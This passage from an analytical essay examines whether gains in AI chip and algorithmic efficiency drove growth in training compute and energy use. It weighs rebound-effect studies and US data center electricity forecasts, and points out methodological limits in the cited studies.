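All these studies measure demand for running models. Demand for training may respond differently, because a software developer can change models in a minute, while the owner of a gigawatt site commits billions of dollars years in advance. If training demand had an elasticity between 0.7 and 1.5, the interval from Demirer and colleagues, cheaper compute would account for 21–45% of the growth in the leading clusters' compute on a log scale. Together, the gains in compute per dollar and per watt would have changed the clusters' power by between −9%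 and +13% a year, while actual power nearly doubled.

### Rising training energy

Some researchers attribute more of the growth to efficiency. In *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025), Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford warn that Jevons' paradox could apply to AI and that efficiency gains may not reduce its environmental impact. *Expert Assessment* (2025), which draws on their article, describes a cycle in which companies use the savings from efficiency to enter new markets and create new demand.

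The same report cites a 2022 paper from Meta as a clear industrial example. Meta's electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains, and the report attributes the rise to new uses that the gains encouraged. Meta's engineers were well placed to see why demand grew, but the example covers all the company's AI work and includes no estimate of what demand would have been without the gains.

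Morand, Névéol and Ligozat provide the broadest data in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2026). They estimated the training energy of 234 models released over about a decade, roughly a quarter of the models in an Epoch AI database. For 131 models, they used the reported or estimated number of chip-hours. For the other 103, they divided training compute by the chip's speed, which they assumed was 27% of its peak.

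Researchers found that training energy rose exponentially, and that models trained on more efficient chips tended to use more energy. They interpret this as a sign of rebound, because developers seem to have used the efficiency gains for larger training runs instead of lower energy use.

The analysis does not separate the effect of efficiency from the passage of time. The regression for training energy uses only the model's release date, which explains 32% of the variation. The comparison between energy and chip efficiency doesn't control for the date. Energy and efficiency both rose over the decade, so they would appear related even if neither affected the other.

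Power use and efficiency could have risen together even if better efficiency reduced the power developers needed. If developers had wanted 2.5 times as much compute each year regardless of power, they would have used less power with better chips than without them. But their power use would still have grown alongside compute per watt, so a chart of one against the other would slope upward.

Morand and colleagues also examine software efficiency, which they measure as training compute per parameter. They expected this number to fall as model designs improved, but it stayed level or rose. However, compute per parameter is usually approximated as six times the number of training tokens, so it rises whenever a developer trains on more text, even if the software has become more efficient.

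A better test would compare developers with similar budgets in the same year, some of whom had to use less efficient chips. US export rules created roughly these conditions in China. But the H20s sold there also provided much less compute per dollar than H100s, so a comparison would mix the effect of this difference with that of compute per watt.

The energy data are more useful for checking a prediction that David Patterson of Google and colleagues made in their 2022 article, *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*. According to Morand and colleagues, Patterson's group expected frequent hardware upgrades and more efficient models to reduce the footprint.

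The largest training runs have so far used more energy over time. Estimates from cluster power and training time suggest that training Grok 3 used roughly 8.6 times as much energy as training GPT-4, if both clusters drew the same fraction of their capacity. For emissions from electricity to stay the same, Grok 3's power supply would have had to emit 88% less carbon per kilowatt-hour than GPT-4's.

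Morand and colleagues tested whether cleaner electricity could have offset the growth. They recalculated the carbon footprints of models released from 2019 onward as if the carbon emitted per kilowatt-hour had fallen 25% every year, and the footprints still trended upward. Manufacturing the hardware accounted for a median of 23% of a model's carbon footprint. Upgrading chips more often saves electricity but adds to manufacturing emissions.

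Patterson and colleagues had also reported that AI's share of Google's energy use was steady. Google's total energy use was growing, so AI still used more energy each year.

### Compute growth before and after deep learning

EPRI's paper with Epoch AI is more cautious about whether better efficiency caused the larger clusters. Training compute for frontier models has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, despite large changes in model design and training methods. One explanation is that developers need time to prepare more data and run experiments before each larger model. If so, better chips would reduce power use instead of speeding up compute growth.

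But EPRI warns that compute, efficiency and duration are not independent. A breakthrough in chip efficiency could lead developers to scale up faster, especially if power were limiting them. A switch to shorter number formats could have the same effect because it increases compute per chip as well as per watt.

Training compute has also grown as algorithms have become more efficient. EPRI cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given language-model result by about two thirds each year. Developers could have matched the previous year's models with a third of the compute, but they used about four times as much as the year before. In January 2025, DeepSeek, a developer known for training with little compute, released a strong model called R1. Every large US cloud company then announced a substantial increase in AI investment for the year. This doesn't show that R1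 caused the increases, since the companies' spending was already growing quickly.

Steady compute growth can't show whether better efficiency caused the larger clusters either. Chip efficiency also improved at a fairly steady rate after 2018, so there was little chance to see how developers would respond to a change in that rate.

Before deep learning took off in the early 2010s, the compute used to train AI models grew only about 1.4 times a year, according to EPRI. Computers in general were becoming 31–55% more efficient each year, at least as fast as leading AI chips have improved in a fixed number format since 2018. Compute therefore grew 1.4 times a year in the earlier period and 4.2 times a year in the later one, despite similar gains in efficiency. Something else must explain most of the difference, and the obvious candidate is the success of deep learning.

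Better chips may have played a larger role in the years in between. Training compute grew 6.7-fold a year until 2018. From the GTX 580 to the V100, compute per watt rose about 80% a year, counting the move to 16-bit matrix units. But developers were also moving from desktop machines to large clusters, which would have produced rapid growth even with the same chips.

Without better chips, compute very probably would not have grown as much as it has since AlexNet. At the efficiency of AlexNet's GTX 580s, Colossus 1 would have needed about 65 GW instead of 300 MW. That is three times the average power use of all US data centers in 2024.

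No developer could have built such a cluster, so better chips were necessary for today's clusters, even though they don't explain why compute growth sped up. This also limits how long the first of the three cases can apply, since developers might have accepted 2.5 times as much power for one year but not for a decade.

### Why data center electricity stopped being flat

Better efficiency does not always come with higher energy use. Morand and colleagues report that *Recalibrating Global Data Center Energy-Use Estimates* (Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues, 2020) found that the world's data centers used only about 5% more electricity in 2018 than early in the decade. Demand for computing grew exponentially over the same period. In a similar comparison in *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026), data center workloads rose 340% while energy use rose only 20–70%.

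Flat energy use doesn't prove that there was no rebound. If people used more computing only because it had become cheaper, the rebound was about 100%. If online video and smartphones would have spread just as fast with less efficient servers, the rebound was 0% and the efficiency gains prevented a large increase in electricity use.

Total electricity use can also stay flat while individual sites grow. Much of the saving in the 2010s came from moving work from small, inefficient server rooms to large cloud data centers. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* also credits better use of each server, more efficient equipment and lower cooling overhead.

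AI developers can't repeat most of that saving because they already use large, efficient data centers. Smith and colleagues estimate that US facilities for AI equipment had an average PUE of 1.145 in 2024 and will reach 1.136 in 2030, which would save less than 1% of their power. Further gains have to come mainly from chips, software and better use of the equipment.

Demand for AI computing has also grown much faster than chip efficiency. EPRI reports that the total computing capacity of installed Nvidia chips grows by a factor of about 2.3 a year. If efficiency improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, power use still grows by a factor of about 1.64. Power use would stay flat only if the average efficiency of all installed chips also rose by a factor of 2.3 each year.

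National electricity figures show the change:

| Year | US data center electricity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 2017 | 60–80 TWh | Industry estimates |
| 2024 | 192 TWh | Smith and colleagues |
| 2028 | 464 TWh | Smith and colleagues, forecast |
| 2030 | 649 TWh (521–843) | Smith and colleagues, forecast |

Data centers used 4.7% of US electricity in 2024 and are forecast to use 11.8% in 2030. AI is only part of the reason for the increase, since ordinary servers also used more electricity between 2018 and 2024. In the 2030 forecast, however, AI servers make up almost 40% of servers and use 84% of the servers' electricity.

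Most of that would go to running models. Smith and colleagues assume that training's share of AI server power will fall from about 35% in 2024 to 20% in 2030. Even so, training would use around 70 TWh in 2030 before cooling and other overhead, about as much as all US data centers used in 2017. The forecast therefore gives little reason to think that training's energy use is about to shrink.

Smith and colleagues conclude that growing demand for computation more than offsets the gains in efficiency. Their model multiplies forecasts of how many servers and chips companies will buy by the power each one uses. It does not estimate how much hardware companies would buy if the chips were less efficient, so its totals are consistent with better efficiency causing much of the growth in demand or none of it.
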